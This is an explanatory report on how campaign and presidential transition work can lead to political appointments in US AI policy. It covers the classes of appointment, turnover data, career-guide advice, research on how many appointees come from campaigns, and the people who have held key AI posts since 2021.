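# Campaign and presidential transition work as a route to AI policy appointments in the US government

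## Which AI policy posts are political appointments, and who fills them?

The president's administration chooses political appointees and can dismiss them at will, and a new administration normally replaces them. They run the White House and the top layers of the federal departments, including the offices that set AI policy. Most of the people who work under them are career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay when the president changes.

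Work on a presidential campaign or transition is one possible route to a political post in AI policy. A transition is the planning and staffing of a new administration, which begins before the election and ends around the inauguration. Career advisers in AI policy and in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, have debated whether this route is worth taking and the drawbacks of tying oneself to one party. Whether it is worth taking depends largely on which posts are political, who fills them and how long people keep them.

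### The four classes of appointment

Every administration has about 4,000 political posts to fill, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve*, a guide for would-be appointees. They fall into four classes.

The president nominates people for about 1,200 of the posts, and the Senate must approve them. These posts include agency heads and their top deputies, general counsels and most ambassadors.

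Another 450 or so are presidential appointees who don't need a Senate vote. They include senior White House aides and many part-time members of boards and commissions.

About 750 political appointees are non-career members of the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers just below the top appointees. About nine in ten of the service's nearly 7,000 members are career civil servants. The nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* counted 5,837 career executives and 770 political ones in January 2026. By law, political appointees can fill no more than 10% of the positions allocated across the government, or 25% in a single agency. Vacant positions count toward the total, so a wave of career departures in 2025 raised the political share of filled positions to 11.7% without breaking the cap.

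Schedule C is the most junior class, with about 1,550 posts. Its members do confidential or policy work for a more senior appointee, as special assistants, policy advisers, legislative liaisons or chiefs of staff. Their salaries in Washington range from $29,299 to $191,900, according to the Center for Presidential Transition, and some have real authority in their agencies, though the class is junior. No law limits how many Schedule C appointees a president can have.

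These are round numbers for a typical administration, and the second Trump administration has exceeded them. On July 31, 2026, it had 2,928 non-career senior executives and Schedule C appointees in place, compared with the about 2,300 implied by the usual count. The previous record was 2,531, under President Clinton, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*.

### The Plum Book

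The government publishes no list of openings for appointees. The closest substitute is the Plum Book, a directory of the jobs that Congress printed every four years just after the presidential election. The last printed edition, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *United States Government Policy and Supporting Positions* (2024), covers more than 7,000 posts as they stood on July 16, 2024. Each entry gives the job's title and location, the holder's name, the pay, any fixed term and a code for the type of appointment.

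Not every job listed in the book is political. Many are senior executive positions that either a civil servant or an appointee may hold, and the book marks those held by a civil servant as "Career Incumbent". If such a position is vacant, the book lists no appointment type, because the next holder could be either.

A website run by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has replaced the printed book. In July 2025 it covered 10,540 political and career posts at 171 federal bodies. GAO's *Federal Workforce Data* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that at least 130 Senate-confirmed posts were missing and more than 600 records had inconsistent or inaccurate information. An AI office with no political post listed on the site may still have one, so readers may need to check other sources.

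### The offices that handle AI

Several of the offices that matter most for AI sit within the Executive Office of the President, which has about 2,000 staff. In 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from a career advice organization with roots in EA, the recommended workplaces include three of them:

- the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science and technology;
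- the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy;
- the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget request and oversees the agencies.

Two others are in the Department of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, including advanced AI chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models.

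The 2024 Plum Book shows how differently the White House and Commerce use the four classes.

| Class | Whole government (approximate) | Executive Office of the President, 2024 | Department of Commerce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed | 1,200 | 12 | 17 |
| Presidential, no Senate vote | 450 | 212 | 1 |
| Non-career senior executive | 750 | 26 | 46 |
| Schedule C | 1,550 | 53 | 131 |

The president fills the typical White House political post directly, without a Senate vote. Examples include the national security adviser and the 2024 White House coordinator for the CHIPS program, which subsidizes American semiconductor production. Only a few top officials, including the directors of the science and budget offices, need Senate confirmation.

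Two thirds of the political posts at Commerce are Schedule C. A policy adviser to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau would typically hold one. The under secretary and the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, are both Senate-confirmed. Non-career senior executives fill management posts between the Schedule C and Senate-confirmed levels.

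The department picks CAISI's director without a Senate vote. In April 2026 it chose a former Anthropic researcher, then switched to another candidate while the first was still onboarding (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The replacement resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST, whom the Senate confirmed in May, has also been acting director of CAISI since July (ANSI, *Movers and Shakers*, 2026).

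Most of the staff in all these places are civil servants. 80,000 Hours estimates that roughly 10% of White House staff are political appointees. The Plum Book's 303 posts in the four classes suggest a share of about 15%, given a staff of 2,000. The National Security Council also borrows career officials from the departments. At the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, the export policy analysts hold career posts, and the bureau has advertised publicly for engineers to work on national security and nonproliferation controls. NIST has career policy advisers too. A person can therefore work on chip controls or AI standards for years without holding a political appointment, though a political appointee above them usually makes the final decision.

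### Who chooses

The president and a few senior aides choose the cabinet, the national security adviser and the heads of the White House offices. The Presidential Personnel Office, which is part of the White House, recruits, vets and approves political appointees for less prominent posts.

Agencies appoint Schedule C staff and non-career senior executives, but they need the Personnel Office's approval. OPM must also authorize each Schedule C position before anyone can fill it. The formal rules are less clear about how much say the agency has in practice. According to the Partnership, the Personnel Office selects every appointee who does not need Senate confirmation, "with varying degrees of consultation" with the appointees already at the agency. An under secretary may be able to bring in a trusted adviser, or the White House may choose the adviser instead.

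The Personnel Office divides its work by policy area. In 2024 it had separate special assistants to the president for economic agencies, national security agencies, climate and science agencies, and domestic agencies. A candidate for an export control job at Commerce and a candidate for an AI job at the Defense Department would probably have dealt with different people.

The office is also small. On July 1, 2026, nine White House staff had personnel work in their titles, compared with 17 at the same point under Biden, 13 in Trump's first term and 14 under Obama, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos*. Titles are an imperfect guide to who does the work, but they are the only public evidence of the office's capacity. Demand for the jobs is high, however, and in past transitions hundreds of thousands of people applied for the roughly 4,000 posts.

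### How long appointees last

Political appointees serve "at the pleasure of the president", so the White House can dismiss them at any time. It also expects appointees in all four classes to resign when a new president takes office. The main exceptions are people with fixed terms, mostly on boards and commissions. Civil servants, including career members of the Senior Executive Service, stay in their jobs.

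Senate-confirmed officials serve about 18 months to two years on average, well short of a four-year term, according to research by the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell that the Partnership cites.

Turnover has been higher than usual since 2025. In the first 18 months of the second Trump administration, 27 Senate-confirmed officials, or 11.4% of the total, left the cabinet departments, compared with an average of about four over the same period under George W. Bush, Obama and Biden. Those who left had waited almost five months for confirmation and then served for eight months. More departures are likely in the third year. Under each of the last four administrations, turnover among these officials in that year was two to six times the rate of the first two years combined.

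At lower ranks, 934 Schedule C appointees and non-career senior executives left government in the same 18 months. The table shows the share of such appointees who had left by that point in recent administrations.

| Administration | Share gone within 18 months |
|---|---|
| Obama | 20.4% |
| Trump, first term | 28.3% |
| Biden | 18.4% |
| Trump, second term | 24.6% |

Even in a calmer administration, about one in five appointees left within 18 months. Departures have come notably early in the current administration, where 44.9% of those who left had less than a year of federal service. Commerce, which houses the export control bureau and CAISI, had the highest departure rate of any cabinet department, at 32.4%. OPM's data count only people who leave government entirely, not appointees who move between agencies, so posts change hands more often than these percentages suggest.

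Brookings' *Tracking turnover in the second Trump administration* (2026) put turnover among the most senior White House staff at 37% by June 17, 2026. That rate includes people who were promoted, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* (2026) noted, so it is not comparable to the OPM figures, which exclude them. Staff can also lose their posts when an office shrinks. The National Security Council's staff was cut by a large part in 2025, which a White House official described as "right sizing" in NPR's *Less personnel drama but still sky high turnover* (2026).

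### Two changes since 2025

The line between political and career posts has moved since Trump returned to office, through two new employment categories with confusingly similar names.

Schedule Policy/Career removes job protections from some civil servants who influence policy. Trump created it in 2020 as "Schedule F". Biden revoked it, Trump restored it in January 2025 under its new name, and the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) final rule took effect on March 9, 2026. The first transfers came on June 3 with the executive order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026). The order covered about 8,000 employees, according to FEDmanager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*. OPM had first estimated 50,000, according to the American Institute of Physics.

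These remain career posts. Under the order, agencies must hire on merit and without regard to political affiliation, and the holders are not expected to resign when a president leaves. But an agency can now dismiss them without the usual lengthy procedures, and they lose the right to appeal. The grounds for dismissal in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) include poor performance, misconduct and "subversion of Presidential directives". The White House says party affiliation will play no part in removals. The Partnership fears that the schedule will drive out experienced career staff, and counts it among the ways a president can create posts that are political in practice but not formally classed as such.

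AI policy staff are among those affected. The order's appendix lists export policy analysts, senior advisers and a director of technology at the export control bureau, along with senior policy advisers at NIST. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, warned that not everyone with a listed title was necessarily moved, so some analysts at the bureau may still have protection. It also warned that this first batch is probably not the last.

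Unions said in February that they would revive their lawsuits against Schedule Policy/Career, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled against the administration on a separate issue, the firing of career staff based on the president's constitutional powers alone (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). The ruling did not strike down Schedule Policy/Career.

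Schedule G, by contrast, is openly political. Trump created it on July 17, 2025 for non-career staff who make or advocate policy, and the White House's *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* defines its posts as ones whose holders normally change with the president. Schedule C already covered "confidential or policy-determining" work, so Schedule G fills a narrow legal gap. The order mentions only the Department of Veterans Affairs by name, but OPM's instructions opened the schedule to any agency with the power to make such appointments, including those that deal with AI. Kupor (2025) explained to agency heads in *Guidance on Executive Order Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* that each appointment goes through the agency's White House liaison to the Presidential Personnel Office. There is no cap on the number of posts. The Partnership's record totals leave out Schedule G,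 so if agencies have used it much, the administration has more political appointees than those totals show.

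## What do the career guides advise, and how does campaign or transition work lead to a post?

Four 80,000 Hours guides touch on this route, but none presents campaigns as the main way into a political appointment. A 2020 post by an anonymous civil servant comes closest to doing so.

### What the guides advise

The oldest of the four is 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which the organization revised in 2023. The guide concluded that political appointees are likely to have the most influence over US AI policy, and that career senior executives also have a good deal. It ranked seven ways to start out, none of which was campaign work: a job at a leading AI company, a government fellowship, graduate research on AI policy, a Washington think tank, a congressional staff job, a prestigious master's degree followed by a federal job, and contract work for a government research agency.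 It also mentioned a shortcut to an appointment, through a successful career in academia or a think tank, but warned that this was "extremely competitive".

In its November 2025 guide to AI policy workplaces, 80,000 Hours wrote that an appointment isn't typically a first career move "unless you're unusually connected". Most people reach the White House after years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank.

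*US electoral politics*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, is the guide most favorable to campaign work. According to the review, many politicians, including the most senior, give jobs in a legislature or an executive branch to people who have worked on campaigns. Those jobs could be in a governor's office or the White House, and the review gives no figures for how often campaign staff get them. Its main argument for campaign work is that good staff can swing close elections. Its list of common campaign departments includes fundraising, data, communications and voter protection, but not policy, so many campaign jobs would involve little or no work on AI.

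A second 2026 review, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, recommends campaign work more narrowly, as a possible route to a job on the candidate's congressional staff if the candidate wins. 80,000 Hours had the November 2026 midterms in mind. On political appointments, it says only that they almost always require affiliation with the party that holds the White House.

The anonymous civil servant linked appointments much more closely to campaigns in *U.S. Executive branch appointments*, which appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, during the 2020 transition. The civil servant wrote that Obama and Trump had both put fairly young people in significant posts, and that these people typically had a connection to the campaign or earlier experience with the candidate or a senior member of the candidate's team. For someone early in their career with neither a connection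 nor well-developed expertise, the civil servant considered an appointment "somewhat of a long shot" but still worth trying for.

This claim applies only to early-career appointees, and either campaign work or a past job with one of the candidate's senior advisers would count. The author offered no data to support it.

The post also included a matchmaking form for EA members who wanted an appointment or could help others get one. The author planned to pass promising résumés to acquaintances with ties to the Biden transition. Two commenters were uneasy about readers giving personal details to an anonymous account with no posting history. The author had been advised to stay anonymous because vetters may scrutinize anything an applicant has published. They replied that they had spent about ten years at a cabinet-level agency, were not on the transition team, and had mostly "weak ties" to the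 incoming administration. Aaron Gertler, who had seen a draft, knew the author's real name and vouched for them. Nobody in the thread reported getting a job through the form.

### The $425 million estimate

80,000 Hours' case for aiming at senior government posts rests partly on a rough estimate of how much public money each official oversees. In its 2019 article, 80,000 Hours divided the annual discretionary budget, the part of federal spending that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level of seniority. The article's text still gives the original budget of $1.2 trillion, which would work out at $300 million per appointee. Its table uses the 2022 figure:

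$1.7 trillion ÷ 4,000 appointees = $425 million per appointee per year

The same method gives $142 million per person for the 12,000 senior executives and appointees, $4.6 million per federal employee in Washington, and about $700,000 per federal employee overall.

80,000 Hours calls this "more of an upper bound" on average influence, because the method counts the same money several times. It assigns the whole $1.7 trillion to the 4,000 appointees, then again to the 2.3 million employees. Appointees also answer to superiors and have to delegate parts of their budgets.

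The average also counts a cabinet secretary and a junior scheduler as one appointee each. 80,000 Hours guesses that this method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones. The figure doesn't measure how much difference an appointee makes either, since someone else would otherwise oversee the same money.

Budgets may be a poor measure of influence in AI policy. An official who helps write an export rule for AI chips can affect a whole industry while spending very little. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about negotiating international agreements, and adds that very few of the 4,000 posts involve AI.

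### From the campaign to the transition

People usually start on this route as campaign staff or as outside policy advisers, who help draft proposals while keeping their jobs at a university, company or think tank. The route is also open to people who don't work for the front-runner. According to Harvard Law School's *A quick guide to working on political campaigns*, they may find it easier to get a prominent role, and nominees commonly hire staff from rivals who have dropped out of the primaries.

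The transition team starts out separate from the campaign and much smaller. The Partnership for Public Service's *Presidential Transition Guide* (2023), a manual for candidates and their staff, recommends that planning start by the spring of the election year. Before the election, normally only senior campaign staff deal with the transition team. Other campaign workers join after the election, when the team grows rapidly.

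| Transition | Staff before the election | Staff after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2008 | Fewer than 15 | 450 full time |
| Trump, 2016 | About 30 | More than 500 |
| Biden, 2020 | More than 50 | 2,200 |

This growth is a large part of why campaign work is useful. The transition needs hundreds of people within days, and the new leadership knows the campaign's staff, who are available because their jobs are about to end.

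Someone who wants an AI post would most likely work on policy, agency review or personnel. The policy team uses a "promises book", which lists the candidate's campaign commitments, to draft executive orders, budgets and plans for the first months in office. Anyone who helped write the candidate's position on AI would be an obvious recruit.

Agency review teams study a department's work, budget, staff and most urgent decisions, then brief its incoming head. A reviewer at the Department of Commerce, for example, might meet the career officials who run chip export controls and later brief the new secretary on them. The teams also work out what expertise each agency's new leaders will need, so their members are well placed to suggest candidates. Reviewers at national security agencies need a security clearance. On Biden's team, 200 to 250 people got one between the election and the inauguration.

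The personnel team recruits and vets appointees, and can have 100 or more members. For each top post, it lists five to ten people, checks their public records without contacting them, and later gives the president-elect a choice of three to five. Much of this work is unpaid. In Obama's 2008 transition, volunteers did all of the vetting and made up about two thirds of the groups that handled each policy area.

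Working on the transition doesn't guarantee a job in the administration, and people can lose their place on the team within weeks. Shortly after the 2016 election, Trump replaced the transition's chair, Chris Christie, with Mike Pence. The new leaders didn't use some of the earlier planning, and they dropped some of the roughly 50 people whose names had gone to the FBI for security clearance. They also removed many lobbyists from the transition's agency teams. In 2020, Biden's transition required anyone who had been a registered lobbyist in the previous 12 months to get its general counsel's approval. A similar rule in 2028 could affect people who have lobbied for AI companies or AI safety groups.

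During Trump's second transition, some senior people moved from campaign or transition work into government posts. Axios (2024) reported that James Blair, the campaign's political director, would become a White House deputy chief of staff. Michael Kratsios helped lead the transition's work on technology policy before Trump chose him to direct the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios (2025). But Kratsios had already been chief technology officer in Trump's first term, so his transition work may have been more a result of his standing with Trump's team than a cause of it.

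### Referral, vetting and offer

Anyone can submit a résumé to the transition's website. In the days after Obama's victory in 2008, 253,000 people did so, according to *U.S. Executive branch appointments*, or about 63 for every post, including the many posts for which the new administration already had someone in mind.

Few staff read these applications. Jonathan McBride, who ran the Presidential Personnel Office under Obama, said on a Partnership for Public Service podcast that the office had just over 50 people working more or less full time, plus liaisons in the agencies. His former employer, the investment company BlackRock, hired about as many people each year as the office did, but had a human resources department of more than 400.

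A referral from someone the personnel team trusts gets an application out of this pile. Sistla and Cooper (2024), in *A Public Jobs Board For A Fairer Political Appointee Hiring Process*, wrote that news of openings often spreads only by word of mouth and that most of the jobs have no written description. Their organization, the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, had trained hundreds of science and technology fellows who were interested in appointments. Sistla and Cooper knew of none who had got one except through networking.

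This is good evidence that contacts matter in technology policy, though it comes from one program and from advocates of a more open system. It is weaker evidence that campaign work in particular matters, because "networking" also covers former bosses, colleagues and classmates. Sistla and Cooper also noted that campaign and transition staff often lack specialized technical or scientific skills, and suggested that a new administration advertise the jobs that need them.

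Transition workers may also need a referral. Some transitions have kept their personnel team separate from other staff to protect confidentiality, even giving it separate computers, so an agency reviewer can't assume that the personnel team will notice good work. The Partnership for Public Service advises personnel teams to draw up candidate lists with the policy and agency review teams, but a reviewer may still need a team leader to put their name forward.

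The next step is vetting, in which candidates answer questionnaires about their finances, employment and personal history, and interview with the personnel team or the agency. After a preliminary offer, they submit forms for a background investigation and a financial disclosure. Agency ethics officials then look for conflicts of interest, which an appointee may have to resolve by changing their investments. This could affect people who own shares in AI companies. Robert Rizzi, a lawyer who guides nominees through the process, told the Partnership for Public Service podcast that unpaid taxes are a common problem, even when accidental. The appointment becomes official only after these checks and, for the most senior posts, a Senate vote.

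### Think tanks, affinity groups and former bosses

Many people get a referral without working on a campaign. New administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their outlook, especially during the transition. 80,000 Hours notes that when a senior think tank researcher gets an appointment, junior colleagues sometimes follow them into entry-level political jobs. Officials it interviewed for its 2019 article similarly recommended finding someone who is rising quickly in the field, earning their trust and becoming indispensable to them. They thought this could bring influence faster than almost any other approach, given some luck in the choice of mentor.

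A tie to a politician can work the same way. Axios reported that Trump chose Gail Slater to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division after she had advised JD Vance on economic policy. Slater had also spent a decade at the Federal Trade Commission.

Affinity groups, which promote people who share a background, profession or cause, offer another route to a post. In some administrations they have collected applicants' materials before the inauguration, according to Harvard Law School's *Presidential transition and new administration resources*. The personnel team then gets a smaller, prescreened group of candidates.

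### How the parties organize recruitment

Republicans had the more centralized effort before the 2024 election. Project 2025, which the conservative Heritage Foundation organized with allied groups, combined a policy program with a personnel database and a training course for would-be appointees. The investigative news organization ProPublica published the training videos in August 2024. In one, Rick Dearborn and Ed Corrigan, two leaders of Trump's 2016 transition, explained how a transition works and how to become an appointee. Dearborn had been the transition's executive director after the election, and Corrigan had directed domestic policy appointments.

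The training and the database were not officially part of Trump's operation. Trump disowned Project 2025 during the campaign but later appointed several of its contributors, including Russell Vought as budget director.

Democrats have relied more on separate groups. According to *Federal Executive Branch Appointments*, the American Constitution Society publishes a guide to appointments and uses its network to help "talented, progressive lawyers" enter federal government. In 2020, Clean Energy for Biden and the LGBTQ Victory Institute also tried to place people in the new administration. Each of these groups serves one profession, community or cause, whereas Project 2025 recruited conservatives for the whole government. A Democratic AI specialist who isn't a lawyer may therefore depend more on a think tank, a former boss or the campaign itself.

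The Tech Talent Project works with both parties. Former technology leaders from the Obama and Trump White Houses founded it in 2017, according to its *Memos for a Tech Transition* (2020). For the 2020 transition, it brought together more than 80 experts, who wrote advice on technology at nine agencies. An Obama technology official and a domestic policy aide to George W. Bush led the work.

The group also recruits, trains and coaches technologists for government jobs, and says it has matched more than 200 technology leaders with government posts. It is now building a coalition for 2028, according to Tech Talent Project's *Federal transitions*. It focuses on how agencies build and run their technology, so it is likely to suit an engineer or a chief information officer better than someone who wants to write AI regulations. But it lets people prepare for a transition without first choosing a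 party.

### The calendar to January 2029

Trump can't run for a third term, so a new president will take office in January 2029 whichever party wins, and both nominees will need a transition team. The dates in this table from spring 2028 onward apply if the teams follow the schedule that the Partnership recommended for 2024.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2026 to January 2027 | Newly elected members of Congress hire staff, including people from their campaigns. |
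| 2027 | Presidential candidates build their campaigns and recruit policy advisers. The Tech Talent Project researches and writes its memos. |
| First half of 2028 | Primaries take place. Losing campaigns close, and the leading candidates hire some of their staff. |
| Spring 2028 | The likely nominees choose transition chairs and executive directors. |
| June to August 2028 | Transition teams set priorities for appointments. The government offers them office space after the party conventions. |
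| August to October 2028 | The teams request security clearances, vet candidates for top posts and recruit agency reviewers. |
| November 7, 2028 | Election Day. The winner's campaign staff begin to join the transition, and agency reviews start within days. |
| By Thanksgiving, November 23, 2028 | The president-elect chooses key White House staff and nominees for the 50 most important Senate-confirmed posts. |
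| January 2029 | Review teams brief the incoming agency heads. The new president takes office on January 20. |

Some transitions start earlier. Clay Johnson began planning George W. Bush's transition 16 months before the 2000 election; for the 2028 election, that would be July 2027. Such early work might not be public, so people who already know the candidate's circle have the best chance of joining it.

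Under the Partnership's schedule, transition teams recruit agency reviewers in September and October, when most campaign staff are busy trying to win the election. An outside adviser with a job at a think tank may have more time to take part.

The losing nominee's transition ends almost at once. In 2016, the government's agreement with the teams gave the losing team five days to leave its offices. The winning side keeps hiring long after the inauguration. Before 2020, transitions generally had too little time to fill Schedule C and other junior posts and left them until after the inauguration, so a junior campaign worker may wait weeks or months for an offer.

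## How many appointees come from campaigns, and is AI policy different?

Estimates of the share of appointees who worked on a presidential campaign range from 6% to about 40%, depending on the records used and the rank of the posts. Campaign workers are more common in junior posts than senior ones. Most of the senior AI officials appointed since 2021 came from earlier government service, universities, business or think tanks.

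### Obama's first appointees

The broadest count, in *Presidents and Patronage* (2014), covers 1,307 people whom Obama appointed in his first six months: 370 Senate-confirmed officials, 380 non-career senior executives and 557 Schedule C staff. Hollibaugh, Horton and Lewis collected their backgrounds, mostly from published biographies, and calculated the share of appointees with each kind of experience at 57 agencies.

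| Background | Average share across agencies |
|---|---|
| Earlier job in the federal government | 45% |
| Knowledge of the subject from work outside the agency | 44% |
| Earlier job in the same agency | 26% |
| Most recent job in politics | 21% |
| Appointee in the Clinton or Bush administration | 14% |
| PhD | 7% |
| Work on the campaign | 6% |

These are averages of the agencies' percentages, not shares of all 1,307 people. At half or more of the agencies, no appointee's biography mentioned campaign work. The highest share at any agency was 67%.

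Hollibaugh and his coauthors wanted to know where presidents put patronage appointees, people chosen mainly for political benefit, such as rewarding campaign work, and not for expertise. In their model, a president chooses between a patronage appointee and a professional. Either one may cause some policy loss, L, by disagreeing with the president or by making mistakes. The president multiplies that loss by s, the importance of the agency's policies to the president's plans. A patronage appointee also brings a political benefit, b. The president prefers the patronage appointee when:

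b ≥ s × (L for the patronage appointee − L for the professional)

Suppose b is 6 and the campaign worker's loss is 2 points greater than the professional's. At an agency where s is 1, the extra loss counts for 2 with the president, which is less than b, so the campaign worker gets the job. Where s is 5, it counts for 10, so the professional gets the job.

To test this, the authors counted an agency as a priority if it was responsible for an issue in Obama's address to Congress on February 24, 2009. The share of appointees with campaign experience was about 4 percentage points lower at priority agencies than at otherwise similar ones, and the share who came straight from a political job was about 6 points lower. The five measures of expertise were 4 to 8 points higher.

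A gap of 4 points is large when the average is only 6%, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The significance tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-tailed test, the estimates imply p-values of about 0.09 for campaign work and 0.15 for political jobs, so neither would be significant at the usual 5% level.

The study also leaves out presidential appointees who don't need Senate confirmation. This group includes most White House political staff and matters a great deal for AI.

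### What résumés add

Published biographies probably miss a lot of campaign work. For *The Invisible Presidential Appointments*, Lewis and Waterman (2013) used freedom of information requests to get the résumés of 294 Department of Labor appointees under George W. Bush and Obama. About 35% had worked or volunteered on a presidential campaign, and 6% had been on a transition or inaugural team.

| | Senate-confirmed | Non-career senior executive | Schedule C |
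|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 14 | 55 | 217 |
| Presidential campaign | 7% | 30% | 39% |
| Transition or inaugural team | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Expertise in labor policy | 64% | 52% | 17% |

The 7% in the Senate-confirmed column is one person, so it is weak evidence about senior officials in general. The figures for the other two classes are more reliable because the department supplied about half of the résumés in each.

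Among Obama's Labor appointees, 40% listed campaign work on their résumés, far more than the 6% average in the study of published biographies. People who want a political job have good reason to mention even a little volunteering on their résumé, while an official biography may skip it. Labor may also be unusual because it has close ties to the Democratic Party. But Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, also got different results from different sources when they studied Bush's appointees across the government. They found campaign work in about 5% of cases using biographies, and some connection to the campaign in 18.5% using newspaper searches. The newspaper searches also counted looser ties, such as introducing Bush at a rally.

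At the Labor Department, campaign experience varied with the type of job as well as its rank. Only 9% of appointees in key policy-making posts had worked on a presidential campaign, compared with 39% of other appointees. In the key policy-making posts, 69% knew about labor policy, compared with 20% of the others.

Among policy advisers, lawyers and economists, however, campaign work and expertise often went together. Of the appointees in these professional posts, 36% had campaigned, about the same share as elsewhere in the department, and 64% had expertise in labor policy. There were only about 14 of them, but their jobs are the most similar to an AI policy adviser's.

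### The Trump and Biden administrations

There appears to be no comparable count for either president, and the larger academic data sets end too early to provide one. *Loyalty–Competence Trade-offs for Top U.S. Federal Bureaucratic Leaders* (Krause and O'Connell, 2019) covers 1,372 agency leaders from Carter to George W. Bush, and *The Missing Element* (Ouyang, Haglund and Waterman, 2017) uses 3,366 résumés from the Bush and Obama years.

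For Trump's second term, the best substitute is an Associated Press review of the most prominent officials, *These are the people Trump picked for top roles in his administration* (Lodhi, Keller and Kaufmann, 2025). The review covers 46 people, including the vice president. Five (11%) had been employed by one of Trump's campaigns, and 18 (39%) had served in his first administration. Three people were in both groups. Eleven had donated to Trump's campaign or to a political action committee supporting it.

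Four of the five former campaign employees went to the White House: Susie Wiles, Stephen Miller, Dan Scavino and Karoline Leavitt. The fifth, Kimberly Guilfoyle, was Trump's choice for ambassador to Greece. None was picked to run a department. The list is small, covers famous people, and leaves out volunteers and unpaid advisers, but it suggests that studies of the agencies miss some of the posts where campaign staff do best.

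Biden's team had more than 1,000 appointees ready to be sworn in on the first day to posts that didn't need Senate confirmation. The Center for Presidential Transition (2022) wrote that they had "a high degree of previous governing experience" but did not report how many had worked on a campaign. Neither administration's record shows what share of transition team members later received posts.

### How campaign appointees perform

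Gallo and Lewis also tested whether programs did worse under appointees who had worked on the campaign. Between 2002 and 2008, Bush's budget office graded 1,016 federal programs from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Programs run by career officials scored 73 on average, compared with 69 for those run by appointees who hadn't worked on the campaign and 55 for those run by appointees who had.

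Some of this gap could come from the kinds of programs each group ran. After adjusting for budget, type of program, the agency's ideology and other differences, Gallo and Lewis still found that programs under campaign appointees scored 12 to 13 points lower than those under other appointees. When they added people who had worked for the national party, the gap was about 9 points.

The evidence rests on only eight managers who had worked on the campaign and the 57 programs they ran. Adding party workers brought the total to 16 managers and 84 programs. In comparisons of managers within the same department, the gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points and was only marginally significant.

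The scores are open to doubt. In a survey of career officials who had taken part in the grading, only 44% thought the scores at least sometimes reflected real differences between programs. But the gap persisted in an analysis limited to agencies where most of these officials trusted the scores.

Lewis (2024) reviewed the wider research and concluded that programs run by appointees tend to do worse than those run by civil servants, and that the difference is largest for appointees from the presidential campaign. But these scores measure how well programs are managed, and many AI appointees write policy or advise more senior officials instead. Campaign appointees in the study also had less formal education on average than other appointees, so a computer scientist who spends six months advising a candidate may have little in common with them.

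### Experts or loyalists?

Recent presidents of both parties have made AI a priority, so if the 2014 study is right, AI posts should go mainly to experts. Hollibaugh (2017), in *Presidential Appointments and Policy Priorities*, wrote that earlier research had consistently found the most competent appointees in agencies that handle the president's priorities.

The political scientist Parsneau disagreed. According to Hollibaugh and colleagues, he argued in 2013 that presidents give priority agencies more appointees chosen for loyalty and other political reasons, and fewer with experience in the agency, because they want agencies to respond to them and because they distrust experienced bureaucrats. For AI, that would mean more posts for people who had proved themselves to the president, including on a campaign, and fewer for people from NIST or the export control bureau.

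The two sides disagree mainly about whether the president can find experts who are loyal enough. The 2014 model predicts more professionals in priority agencies only if those professionals will follow the president's policies reasonably closely. If they won't, appointing them may hurt the president's policy goals more than appointing a less knowledgeable loyalist would.

The answer may therefore depend on how many AI specialists each party can draw on. At the Labor Department, 36% of Obama's appointees had expertise in labor policy, compared with 22% of Bush's, possibly because few Republicans had built careers in the field. A party with few AI specialists would similarly have to choose between loyalty and expertise more often, so a specialist who had shown loyalty by working on its campaign would be valuable.

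Campaign workers without that expertise would probably end up in public relations, legislative liaison and staff roles. Lewis argued in *Patronage Appointments in the Modern Presidency* that people with mainly political skills tend to get these jobs because personnel officials try to make appointments that look defensible on paper. Presidents also prefer to put them where their mistakes will be less visible. The Department of Commerce attracted so many patronage appointees under George H. W. Bush that it was nicknamed "Bush Gardens". A campaign press officer might find a job there fairly easily but have no part in decisions on AI chips.

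### Who has held the main AI posts?

The table covers five posts and ten people who have held them since 2021, excluding acting officials. Choosing the posts before looking at the people avoids selecting only careers that fit one theory.

| Post | Holder | Took the post | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the science office | Eric Lander | June 2021 | Genetics researcher; co-chaired Obama's council of science advisers |
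| | Arati Prabhakar | October 2022 | Had run NIST under Clinton and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, under Obama |
| | Michael Kratsios | March 2025 | Chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then an executive at Scale AI |
| Lead White House AI adviser | Ben Buchanan | 2023 | Georgetown academic; joined the White House staff in 2021 |
| | David Sacks | January 2025 | Technology investor; hosted a fundraiser for Trump in 2024 |
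| Technology lead at the National Security Council | Tarun Chhabra | January 2021 | Think tank researcher; had served on the council's staff under Obama |
| | David Feith | January 2025 | State Department official in Trump's first term, then a think tank fellow |
| Head of export controls | Alan Estevez | April 2022 | Long Pentagon career, then a consultant at Deloitte |
| | Jeffrey Kessler | March 2025 | Commerce official in Trump's first term, then a trade lawyer |
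| Head of the AI standards center | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 | White House economic policy adviser |

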